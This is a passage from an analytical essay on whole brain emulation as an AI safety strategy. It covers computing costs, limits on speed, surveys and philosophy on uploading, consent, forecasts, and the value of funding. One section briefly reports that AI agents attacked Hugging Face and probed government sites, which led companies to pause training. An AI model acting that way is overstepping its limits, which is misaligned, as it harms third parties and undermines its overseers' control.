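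Most of those operations are unnecessary, because cortical neurons fire only about one to five times a second on average, so more than 99.9% of the updates to a synapse happen when no signal has arrived. A program could instead wait for a signal and then calculate how the synapse had changed since the last one. On the memo's figures, which come from Zanichelli and colleagues' data, this would reduce the total by at most about 47-fold in the detailed case, because the neurons still need continuous updates, which make up 2% of the original work. The memo uses a saving of about 25-fold, while Zanichelli and colleagues expect one of several orders of magnitude.

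Memory then becomes the main limit. The computer has to keep the state of every synapse in fast memory, even inactive ones. At 16 bytes each, the synapses need 2.7 petabytes. Modeling long-term learning roughly doubles that, but storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces the total to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one emulation would need about 40,000 chips.

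The memo's main estimate is lower, at 20,000 chips, because it assumes that modellers can delete many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model works after such pruning, let alone that a person would keep their memories and character, so the estimate without pruning, 40,000 chips, is safer. Asimov Press also gives a figure of 20,000 chips, but for the simplest possible neurons, so it doesn't confirm the memo's estimate.

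The American supercomputer El Capitan already has enough memory, in theory, to hold one emulation. It has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and can perform more than 10^18 operations per second. However, nobody has the data needed to create the emulation.

### Why five times human speed may be the limit

The program advances the whole brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and the chips must exchange signals before the next step. Running the emulation faster leaves less time for each step. With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to calculate one step.

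| Speed factor s | Time available per step | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | Enough time for calculation and communication |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | About 9 microseconds left for signals and synapses |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | Too short even to update the neurons |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | About one round trip across the network |
| 1,000 | 0.1 microseconds | Light travels only 30 metres |

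Adding chips would speed up the emulation, up to a point. With 200,000 chips, each would have a tenth as many neurons and could update them in about one microsecond. The emulation might then run at tens of times human speed, for ten times the cost per hour. Past that, network delay would take up nearly all the available time.

The memo's communication requirement may be a little too strict. Signals take time to travel along axons, so chips that hold distant brain regions could exchange signals less often than every step. This would ease the network limit, but the chips would still need 11 microseconds to update the neurons.

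Hanson and Salamon both assumed that emulations would run at about 1,000 times human speed. That is understandable, because transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, but an emulation spends much of its time moving data, and the speed of moving data has improved slowly. Over the past few decades, chips' peak calculating speed has grown about 3-fold every two years, memory speed 1.6-fold, and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, those rates give improvements of about 240-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold.

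Neuromorphic chips could change these estimates. They imitate the layout of a brain by keeping memory close to the circuits that use it, and they compute mostly when a signal arrives. Intel's Hala Point system has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 such systems to match the number of neurons in a human brain, and around 1,300 to match the number of synapses. The chips work best with simple neuron models, so their value for emulation depends on whether such models are good enough.

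Developers might also compress an emulation by training a smaller neural network to imitate it, which is called distillation. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10^15 operations per second might be enough to match what the brain does. About 15 H100s could supply that, and it is 14,000 times less than the detailed model needs before any savings. If distillation worked that well, the network might run at 100 times human speed or more. But it would have to learn how the person changes over years, which could mean running the original emulation for years to produce examples. There would also be less reason to think it shared the person's motives, because it would only imitate the emulation.

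### What an hour of emulation would cost

At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. An emulation running at five times human speed (s = 5) would cost $8,000 per subjective hour. That is 40 times the $200 an hour that the memo uses for a senior professional. At human speed (s = 1), the emulation would cost 200 times as much as the professional. Without pruning, the emulation's costs would double.

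Even this comparison is generous, because it treats every hour as working time, and an emulated person would presumably need sleep and rest. If they worked 2,000 hours in each subjective year, a working hour at s = 5 would cost about $35,000. The operator could avoid some of this cost by restoring a rested copy for each short task.

An AI system can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents at current prices, whereas an emulation writing it at normal speed could easily use $100,000 of computing. The 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The cost of emulation rules out Hanson's economy of cheap emulated workers on present hardware.

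A safety team under proposal (b) wouldn't need to make a profit. Ten emulations at s = 5 would cost about $3.5 billion a year and live a combined 50 subjective years in that time. That cost is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI, but the same money would employ about 8,750 biological researchers for a year at the memo's professional rate. The emulations would be worth the money only if the work needed particular people to think for longer than the calendar time available.

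Proposal (c) is far beyond current hardware. Emulating eight billion people would take 160 trillion H100s. The memo uses a forecast that the world's total AI computing power will equal about 100 million H100s by the end of 2027.

### How long it would take after AGI

If AGI arrives first, as the memo predicts, it could speed up emulation by taking over the tracing, writing the simulation software and choosing the most useful experiments. But much of the remaining work is physical. Neurons would still take months to mature, tissue would need weeks of chemical treatment, and the team would want to test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain. The memo estimates about six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically a year or longer. Asimov Press also doubts that AI could speed up every part of such a long chain of laboratory work.

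The six-month figure looks very optimistic. Scanning a brain in three months would take about 64,000 of the faster microscopes, and manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The memo assumes around $10 billion of equipment for this, but manufacturers would have to expand their factories before the scan could start.

Testing could take even longer. To learn whether an emulated person stays sane and honest for 20 subjective years, someone has to run one for that long, which takes four calendar years at s = 5. Running many copies at once would reveal common problems sooner, but not a problem that takes 15 subjective years to develop. A government in a hurry might put the first emulations to work after a few months of tests, when the slow errors in their update rules had barely begun to show.

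## Whether people would accept uploading: surveys, consent and personal identity

Proposal (c) would fail unless most people chose to upload, however cheap and reliable emulation became. Researchers have done little to find out how many would. They have mostly asked specialists whether a person would survive uploading, and ordinary people whether it is acceptable for someone else to upload.

### Survival or death

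The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked academic philosophers 100 questions, including "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). About 1,000 philosophers answered that question. The survey also asked about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one from new matter.

In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues put a similar question to 22 people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope that future technology can revive them. The question was whether the best possible emulation would be a genuine revival, with continuity of experience.

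| Group and question | Survival | Death | Unsure or other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers on uploading | 28% | 54% | 18% |
| Philosophers on the teletransporter | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Biostasis practitioners on emulation | 73% | 23% | 5% |

The difference between the first two rows suggests that some philosophers object more to running on a computer than to being copied. The comparison is rough because the two questions went to overlapping but different groups.

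Neither survey is strong evidence of what the public thinks. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the PhilPapers survey, and the respondents have unusual training in this sort of puzzle. The practitioners have built careers around the hope of revival, and there were so few of them that each counts for almost five percentage points. McKenzie and colleagues add that someone can believe emulation would be revival without wanting to be emulated. A person who expects to wake up inside a computer, for instance, has more reason to worry about who controls that computer.

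Enthusiasts are divided too. *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* reports that 43% of respondents cared as much about the person they would be in 200 years, after a destructive upload, as about themselves today. The survey's author found that figure bafflingly high, but it is still a minority of a group unusually open to the idea.

### Who approves and who condemns

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four psychology studies of ordinary people's moral reactions to uploading, with 952 participants in total. In the first, 268 Americans recruited online read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines. The machines replace his neurons one by one and copy them to a computer. His body goes limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements such as "What the scientist did should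 be illegal".

People who read and watched a lot of science fiction were more approving. Religious people and those who cared strongly about moral purity were more condemning. The team repeated the experiment with 160 visitors to a library in Espoo, Finland, and varied where the scientist's mind went: a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The destination made no significant difference. Exposure to science fiction and concern for purity were again linked to people's judgments, but religion had no effect once the researchers accounted for moral values.

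Across the studies, it also didn't seem to matter whether the scientist's body died. That's surprising if participants were judging whether he had killed himself, but they already knew from the story that he woke up. They were therefore judging an upload that worked, and most philosophers doubt that uploading would work.

Older people condemned uploading more than younger people did, although this link also weakened after the researchers accounted for moral values. Acceptance might rise as people who grew up with the idea replace those who didn't, or people might become warier with age. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these two possibilities.

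*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), a later study of 1,007 people, found the least approval of uploading among those who both believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their own lives mattered. If this holds worldwide, proposal (c) would face the most resistance in very religious countries.

These studies explain why some people approve of uploading more than others do, but they don't show what share of the public would upload. Approving of a stranger's choice is much easier than agreeing to have your own brain sliced.

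### Whether an upload would be conscious

Two questions lie behind people's answers: whether an upload would have any experiences at all, and whether it would be the person who was scanned. The philosopher David Chalmers separates them. On the first, Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, sides with functionalists, who think that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another. Biological theorists think that it requires living tissue. His argument starts from gradual replacement:

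1. Surgeons replace one neuron with an artificial part that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, then do the same for the next, until no neurons are left.
2. The person's behaviour never changes, so they keep saying that they are conscious.
3. If their consciousness disappeared along the way, it did so either suddenly or gradually.
4. A sudden loss would mean that a single tiny part made the difference between full experience and none, which is hard to believe.
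5. A gradual loss would mean that at some point the person had, say, stopped experiencing colour while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. That is hard to believe too.
6. So consciousness probably remains throughout, and a complete upload would have it.

The fifth step is the weakest. The artificial parts guarantee that the person will insist nothing has changed, whatever happens to their experience, so the insistence isn't evidence that their experience is the same. Someone already convinced that consciousness is biological can accept that such a person would be badly wrong about their own mind. The argument also covers only perfect replacements, which excludes an emulation with its weakest synapses deleted and its update rules partly guessed.

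In Flux's *The myth of mind uploading* (2026), Jaeger rejects the premise uploading depends on, that a mind can be separated from the body as a pattern of computation. Jaeger argues that such a pattern is only a description, which scientists abstract from a continuous tangle of electrical, chemical and mechanical processes. In Jaeger's view, mistaking that description for the mind itself is an example of what the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called the fallacy of misplaced concreteness.

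Jaeger compares the replacement argument to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one at a time. The planks can be replaced because a ship has a definite job and its planks are separate parts with definite shapes. Neurons may be different; for example, a replacement that copied only a neuron's electrical signals would leave out its neuropeptides.

That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could build a perfect replacement, but Chalmers openly assumes that one is possible and asks what would follow. He also points out that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer really is a computer. The charge of confusing map and territory assumes that consciousness is more like wetness than like computing, which is the point in dispute. Jaeger also objects that no experiment could test the computational view. But an emulation would claim to be conscious whether or not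 it was, so experiments can't easily support the biological view either.

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively accept that a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious. Philosophers in general are less sure. In the 2020 survey, 39% of respondents thought some future AI systems would be conscious and 27% rejected the idea.

### Whether it would be the same person

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the original. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kind of experiences, but Chalmers would still die if someone killed him and spared the twin.

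He then gives an argument for each side. In the first, a scan copies Dave into a computer without harming him. Most people would say that the biological Dave is still Dave and keeps his house and his marriage, and that the digital one is a copy. If the digital one isn't Dave in this case, it's hard to see how destroying the original would make the digital one Dave.

Now suppose surgeons instead replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It seems absurd that any one of these operations would kill him, so he apparently survives them all. If he would also survive the same process in a day or a minute, it's hard to see why replacing his whole brain at once should kill him.

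The two arguments can't both be right. An optimist can answer the first by treating the scan as a split, in which Dave survives as both people. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this kind of survival is what matters, even if neither person is strictly identical to the original. A pessimist can answer the second by saying that the intermediate stages are what allow a person to survive. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before a destructive upload, and he is fairly confident only about gradual uploading.

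Gradual replacement would need something like a tiny machine for every neuron, while the methods under development involve slicing up a dead brain. The first people to upload would therefore have to use slicing, which has the weaker philosophical case for preserving personal identity. Wiley and Koene argue that the two methods are equivalent in this respect. Even if they are right, a pessimist could take the equivalence to mean that people would not survive either method.

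More neuroscience probably won't settle whether a person survives uploading, because people who agree about every physical fact can still disagree about what counts as survival. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 67% of philosophers who thought identity depends on psychology said that a person survives teletransportation, compared with 12% of those who thought it depends on biology.

### What each proposal needs

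Proposal (b) depends least on these answers. A small team of emulations could do good safety work whether or not they were conscious or were the same people as the originals, as long as they reasoned and behaved as the originals would have. These questions would still affect recruitment, because volunteers who believed the scan would kill them would have to be willing to die for the project.

Under proposal (a), it would do no great harm if emulations lacked experiences, as long as they worked alongside biological people. If they gradually replaced biological people, however, there could eventually be no one left who has experiences.

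Proposal (c) makes that loss part of the plan. If uploads aren't conscious, uploading everyone would produce the civilisation without conscious beings that Bostrom feared competition would create. This would be an existential catastrophe even though everyone had agreed to it and no AI had attacked anyone.

Suppose the existential risk without uploading is 20%, and there is a 10% chance that uploads aren't conscious. Uploading everyone would then have to reduce the risk from everything else to about 11% to break even. If the chance that uploads aren't conscious is 20% or more, no reduction would make uploading everyone safer. Keeping a large biological population would protect against this mistake, but its members would face more danger per calendar year from the fast society of uploads around them.

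People might not notice if uploading ended conscious experience. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that uploads are conscious. He is probably right about how people would react, but the friends and relatives would behave the same way if they had lost all experience. Public acceptance could therefore become nearly universal without being evidence that uploading was safe.

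Doubts about identity weigh more heavily on people who have more to lose. Gäb's *Should You Upload Your Mind?* opens with a terminally ill patient who is offered uploading on the last day of life. For that patient, even a small chance of survival might be worth taking. A healthy person who expects another 40 years, and thinks there is a 30% chance of surviving the upload, would need to expect about 133 years of equally good life afterwards to break even, and many would refuse the gamble at any odds.

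If people uploaded only when they were dying, proposal (c) would take far too long. Fewer than one person in a hundred dies each year, so it would be decades before most people had uploaded, even if everyone accepted.

### Early emulations that suffer

Researchers would make many emulations that didn't work properly before making one that did. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat them. Under that principle, doing something painful to an emulated mouse would require the same sort of justification as doing it to a living one.

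Faulty human emulations would be much more serious. An error in the update rules might leave someone confused, terrified or in constant pain, and they might be unable to say so. Bostrom and Shulman argue that people shouldn't create minds they expect to suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist, because their makers could have engineered that attitude.

They also think that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. If so, the repeated testing that Salamon recommended can do harm each time. An operator who restores an emulation and repeats a frightening test 1,000 times would cause the fear 1,000 times, even though the emulation remembers none of the earlier runs.

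Researchers could reduce the harm by starting with small animals, stopping a run at the first sign of distress, and keeping the emulation's file until they could repair it. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest saving the states of early AI systems so that people could compensate them later. But these precautions take time, and a team racing to finish before AGI would be tempted to skip them.

### Consent and legal standing

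Biostasis organisations currently begin preserving a person only after they are declared legally dead. McKenzie and colleagues note that starting earlier would preserve the brain better. Scanning a healthy volunteer would depart even further from current practice, and would presumably require an exception to the laws against killing.

Nobody could fully explain the risks to a volunteer for uploading. Gizmodo's *This survey asked neuroscientists if memories can be extracted from the dead* reports that the 312 neuroscientists surveyed largely agreed that memories have a physical basis, but not on what that basis is. A doctor therefore couldn't say which parts of a person the scan would miss.

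The volunteer's consent might not cover the emulation either. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) ask whether an emulation would have to honour a contract that only the original had signed, and whether researchers could ethically shut it down if it stopped seeing the value of the work. The answer depends partly on whether the emulation is the same person as the volunteer. If it is, it signed the contract and may also own the volunteer's house. A new person would not be bound by the contract, would own nothing, and would itself be the laboratory's property.

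A court could avoid the question of personal identity by giving emulations rights of their own. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same abilities and experiences should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They allow that related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, and that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. They also warn that consent is weak protection when employers can choose whom to copy, because every member of an underclass copied from one obedient person would have consented.

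A project could at least avoid emulating people who would hate the result. One respondent in the biostasis survey observed that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would be enthusiastic, while one of a sceptic would be unhappy to learn it was an emulation. Since an emulation would inherit the original's attitude, a cheerful one wouldn't prove that the original had survived.

### Whom to upload first

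Feygin and colleagues looked for guidance in how institutions have chosen astronauts, judges and the first people to have their DNA sequenced. They recommend volunteers between 21 and 65 who are compassionate, are happy with their lives and have little interest in power. They would exclude people with brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violent crime. They would also exclude the project's staff and their families, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

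The researchers would select them in three stages. A worldwide advertisement would attract applicants, who would each write an essay on why they wanted to be uploaded. Deliberately long and tedious tests would then discourage the less committed. Finally, the remaining candidates would live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford, partly to give anyone with doubts time to withdraw.

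The last stage is probably the most valuable, because manipulative people may be keen to apply. PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021) describes a study by Laakasuo's group in which such people were more likely to approve of uploading. Approving isn't the same as volunteering, but if the pattern carries over, a call for volunteers would attract too many of the people a safety project most needs to avoid. They might also do well on questionnaires. Keeping up a false impression through months of shared living would be harder, although a patient manipulator with immortality at stake might manage it.

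Feygin and colleagues would prefer the first uploads to be a team of AI safety researchers, so that the others could respond if one behaved badly. This fits proposal (b), but it conflicts with their wish for someone passive and averse to conflict, because a safety researcher has to be willing to tell powerful people to stop.

They also plan lifelong care for the donors, who would have no secrets left. They suggest seeking consent from close relatives, because the donor's memories would include the relatives' private moments. Much of this assumes that the donor survives the scan. If the scan is destructive, the project needs people who are willing to die and who are experienced AI researchers in their mental prime, kind, stable and unconnected to the project.

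## Forecasts of when emulation could arrive and whether funding it is worthwhile

An emulation project could finish too late even with willing donors, good microscopes and enough computers. Proposal (a) needs emulations to arrive before any other AGI, and proposal (b) needs them before AGI is too powerful to correct. Forecasts for the first human emulation range from the 2040s to the 2120s, while some people who build AI expect it to match human researchers within a few years.

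### When human emulation might arrive

The best-known date for human emulation is 2064. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) credits it to the 2008 roadmap, but Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, calculated it six years later. A Monte Carlo model generates many random scenarios and counts how they turn out. Sandberg generated 100,000, each in four steps:

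1. Choose how much detail an emulation needs, which determines the computing power.
2. Choose a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for the price of computing.
3. Choose a year within the next 30 for serious scanning research to begin. Scanning then takes about ten years on average, and the time needed for the neuroscience varies much more widely.
4. Emulation arrives when the computers, the scanning and the neuroscience are all ready.

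Emulation arrived before 2064 in half of the successful scenarios, before 2053 in a quarter, and before 2040 in 2.4%. In 20% of all scenarios, computers never became good enough. Sandberg warned against taking the 20% figure seriously, but counting those failures lowers the chance of emulation before 2064 to 40%.

The forecast date for emulation depends heavily on how computing improves. Hanson, in *Computing cost floor soon*, objected that an earlier version of the model made the price of computing reach a permanent floor too soon. Sandberg then tried a curve with no floor, and the median moved later, to 2115, because the new curve followed the slow long-run trend in prices instead of the faster recent one.

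Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56% of Sandberg's scenarios. Today's largest supercomputers may already be able to hold one emulation, so the date now depends more on scanning and neuroscience, where the model relies on guesses. The model also puts no limit on the scanning budget, although current cost estimates run to billions of dollars. Sandberg advised readers to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt".

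In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) used four scenarios instead of a calculation. They asked whether tiny probes could record from living brains, and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. In their most likely scenario, emulation works by 2063 and people use it for "moderately cooperative ends".

Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, gives earlier dates in his essay for Asimov Press. He thinks an accurate emulation of a brain the size of a fruit fly's could exist in three to eight years, probably for about $100 million. If that succeeds, a mouse brain emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later, between the late 2060s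 and the late 2090s.

Schons's dates assume far more money than the field has. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts current spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. At $30 million a year, spending $30 billion would take 1,000 years. Schons also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many individuals rather than copy one person. The safety proposals need a copy of a chosen person, which would presumably take longer.

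Neuroscientists in general are less optimistic. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them in late 2024. The median respondent expected emulation of the worm around 2045, the mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the conference attendees contacted responded, and knowing how memory works doesn't make someone good at forecasting technology. But we should learn within the next decade which view is more accurate, because Schons expects an emulated fly or fish by about 2034 if the work is funded, while the median neuroscientist doesn't expect even a worm until around 2045.

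### How these dates compare with forecasts for AGI

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is among those who expect faster AI progress. In May 2026 he gave about a 30% chance that AI would build its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* In July 2026, the combined forecast of about 1,900 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032.

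*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's definition is demanding, requiring AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

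| Forecast | When made | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human emulation, Sandberg | 2014 | Random scenarios | 2064, if it ever arrives |
| Human emulation, Eth and colleagues | 2013 | Judgement about scenarios | By 2063 |
| Human emulation, Schons for Asimov Press | 2026 | Cost trends and talks with experts | Late 2040s if well funded, possibly 20–50 years later |
| Human emulation, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2024 | Survey of neuroscientists | 2125 |
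| AI that builds its successor, Clark | May 2026 | Personal judgement | 60% by end of 2028 |
| AGI, Metaculus | July 2026 | Combined public forecasts | 2032 |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Survey of experts | 2050, if before 2100 |

If the Metaculus date for AGI is right, emulation has almost no chance of coming first under Sandberg's model, which gives it only a 2.4% chance of arriving by 2040. If AGI arrives in 2050 instead, the chance rises to a little under 25%, or under 20% after counting the scenarios in which emulation never arrives.

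Even those figures are probably too high, because work on emulation could produce neuromorphic AI first. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* compares this to the invention of flight. Someone who had built a mostly working mechanical bird could have adapted it into an aeroplane, which is much simpler. As of 2024, however, Hanson still expected emulations to arrive before any other cheap AGI.

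According to the memo, emulation could follow AGI by a few years. If it did, the faster forecasts would put human emulation in the 2030s, decades before Sandberg's median but still too late for proposal (a).

### Earlier expert opinion

AI researchers disagreed about emulation well before language models became powerful. In a survey from the time of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, none of the respondents from the 100 most-cited AI authors chose emulation, compared with 46% of participants from AGI conferences. The two groups gave very similar answers about the other approaches.

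The 46% may include people who expected emulation research to lead to neuromorphic AI, because respondents could choose several approaches and the question was about contributing to machine intelligence. Progress since the survey has come mostly from artificial neural networks trained on large amounts of data, so the most-cited researchers look closer to right so far.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that a later workshop on neuroscience and AI safety rated emulation as potentially the most impactful approach but also the least technically feasible. The paper defends the impact rating on the grounds that emulations need only be safer than the alternatives, and it addresses the low feasibility by proposing digital twins as an easier option.

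### Whether a long pause could give emulation time

Emulation could still matter if governments halted AGI development worldwide for long enough to produce it. In the memo's version of this scenario, the halt begins once AI can do most of the neuroscience, so emulation takes about a year instead of decades.

A pause would also give human researchers more time, which weakens the case for emulating anyone. By the memo's figures, 1% of the AI chips expected to exist by the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulations at five times human speed, which would do as much thinking as 250 people. Emulation would be worthwhile only if the 50 people emulated could do something that a few hundred ordinary researchers couldn't. More chips might be available if the pause left them idle.

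AI companies paused some of their work in 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*). Each company acted alone, and its competitors could continue their work.

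Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. But coordinating the pace would fall well short of a halt. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

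These events make a pause easier to imagine than it was a year earlier, especially one that follows a serious accident. But the memo's scenario requires every leading company and country to stop for a year or more, and nothing so far has come close to that. The memo gives a 10% chance that the geopolitical situation would allow such a pause, assuming emulations would be useful. That estimate seems reasonable, or perhaps slightly high.

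### How the memo estimates the value of funding

The memo estimates how much an extra $100 million spent before AGI would reduce existential risk in the pause scenario. It first estimates the time saved. If AGI is five years away, the memo guesses that the field will otherwise spend $250 million by then, and that all this work will shorten the later effort to build an emulation by one month. The extra $100 million would be about 30% of the total, so the memo credits it with saving 0.3 months.

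Saving that time helps only if the pause would have collapsed just before the emulations were ready. Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulations take T months to build, and the money saves Δ months. The chance that the saving makes the difference is approximately

hΔ × e^(−hT)

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, and has nothing to do with the risk from emulations that the letter stood for earlier. If h is very small, the pause lasts and emulations arrive in time anyway. If h is large, the pause collapses long before they are ready. The expression is largest when h = 1/T, meaning that the pause lasts on average exactly as long as the build. Its value is then

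Δ/(eT)

With Δ = 0.3 and T = 12, this is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. The memo uses 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be so convenient. The 0.3% figure corresponds to an average pause of either about three and a half months or a little over seven years.

The memo then multiplies this by a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle and the 10% chance that a pause is politically possible. Finally, it assumes that having emulations before the pause ends would lower existential risk by 10 percentage points, or 1,000 basis points:

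0.3% × 10% × 10% × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points

At a rate of 0.03 basis points per $100 million, spending $1 billion would lower existential risk by 0.3 basis points (0.003 percentage points), or about 1 in 33,000.

### Which assumptions drive the result

The two 10% chances and the 1,000 basis points are guesses, and the result is proportional to each of them. Raising both chances to 30% would increase the result ninefold, to 2.7 basis points per billion, while lowering both to 3% would reduce it to about 0.03. The memo calls the 1,000 basis points "very underconstrained", so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

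A longer pause has a less obvious effect. The table keeps the memo's other assumptions and changes only the average length of the pause:

| Average length of pause | Chance it lasts the 12 months needed | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2 |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.9 |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4 |
| 20 years | 95% | 0.1 |

A 20-year pause would almost certainly give researchers enough time to produce emulations, so getting them nine days sooner would hardly matter. Long pauses therefore make early funding for emulation less urgent, even though they make emulation itself more valuable.

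The calculation changes if the pause begins before AI can do the neuroscience. Emulation might then take 30 years, and early money could save much more time. If $1 billion brought emulation forward by three years, the highest possible value of Δ/(eT) would be 3/(2.718 × 30), or 3.7%. With the other assumptions unchanged, that gives about 0.4 basis points per billion, compared with the memo's 0.05 for an investment of that size. But this would require a pause lasting decades, which is much less likely than one lasting a year.

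In the memo's model, funding emulation is less worthwhile if AGI arrives later. If AGI is 20 years away, the memo expects the field to spend $3 billion before then, so an extra $100 million saves only 0.1 months, and the estimated reduction in existential risk falls to 0.1 basis points per billion dollars. However, the model leaves out the possibility that emulation arrives before AGI, which is the main reason a later AGI date would favour funding it. If emulation coming first would lower existential risk by 5 percentage points, as in an earlier example, $1 billion could match the memo's 0.3 basis points by raising the chance of emulation coming first by just 0.06 percentage points. Someone who expects AGI around 2050 might well believe $1 billion could raise the chance by that much.

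The memo is more favourable to small grants. It estimates 1.5 basis points per billion for a $10 million investment, because it assumes that the first $10 million would save 0.15 months, half as much as $100 million would. But if the memo credited the grant according to its share of five years' spending, as it does for $100 million, $10 million would be about 4% of the total and would save 0.04 months, or about 0.4 basis points per billion. The case for a small grant therefore depends on finding unusually good work to fund.

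The harm from spillover isn't subtracted from any of these figures. The memo treats bringing AGI forward by about a day per $100 million as negligible, but the benefit it estimates is also tiny. The harm would cancel out the benefit if each lost year of preparation added only about 0.14 percentage points of existential risk, and many people worried about AI would estimate that a lost year adds more.

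### The case for funding emulation anyway

Emulation research has benefits that don't depend on AI risk. Schons writes in his Asimov Press essay that he first became interested in emulation as a way to limit harm from AI, but the speed of AI progress has made him less sure it would help. He now sees more value in using emulations as scientific instruments. Researchers could run some experiments, for example in mental health research, on a model before trying them in living brains. They could also test theories about how neural activity produces personality and consciousness. A medical funder could reasonably pay for this work even if it had no safety benefit, although it would still have to consider spillover.

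Emulation may also be a hedge in case machine learning runs into difficulties. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the two technologies face different obstacles, so one could stall while the other advanced. It adds that progress towards emulation is easier to measure, because researchers can track scanning resolution and simulation speed. However, those measures wouldn't show whether an emulation had preserved the character of the person emulated.

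The field is so small that modest support could change it noticeably. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it has no more than 5,000 people, even counting neighbouring areas of neuroscience, hardware and software, and think that each contributor can profoundly affect its direction. Its size also limits how much money it can use. According to the memo, $1 billion would be an estimated 10 to 50 times the field's annual spending, and would probably have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away, because hiring, training and building laboratories take too long.

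A better use of limited money might be to test whether emulation is feasible. Schons suggests studying whether researchers can infer a brain's activity from its structure and molecules, a question he considers surprisingly underexplored. These studies would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, and a clear negative result could save funders from spending billions on scans that no one could turn into a working model.

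Monitoring progress would cost even less. Sandberg argued that people should watch for signs of emulation even if they think it unlikely, because society might need decades to adapt. He expected plenty of warning if computing power was the last obstacle, since emulated animals would come first. If neuroscience was the last obstacle, a breakthrough could come suddenly, after years of little apparent progress, when most people had stopped paying attention.
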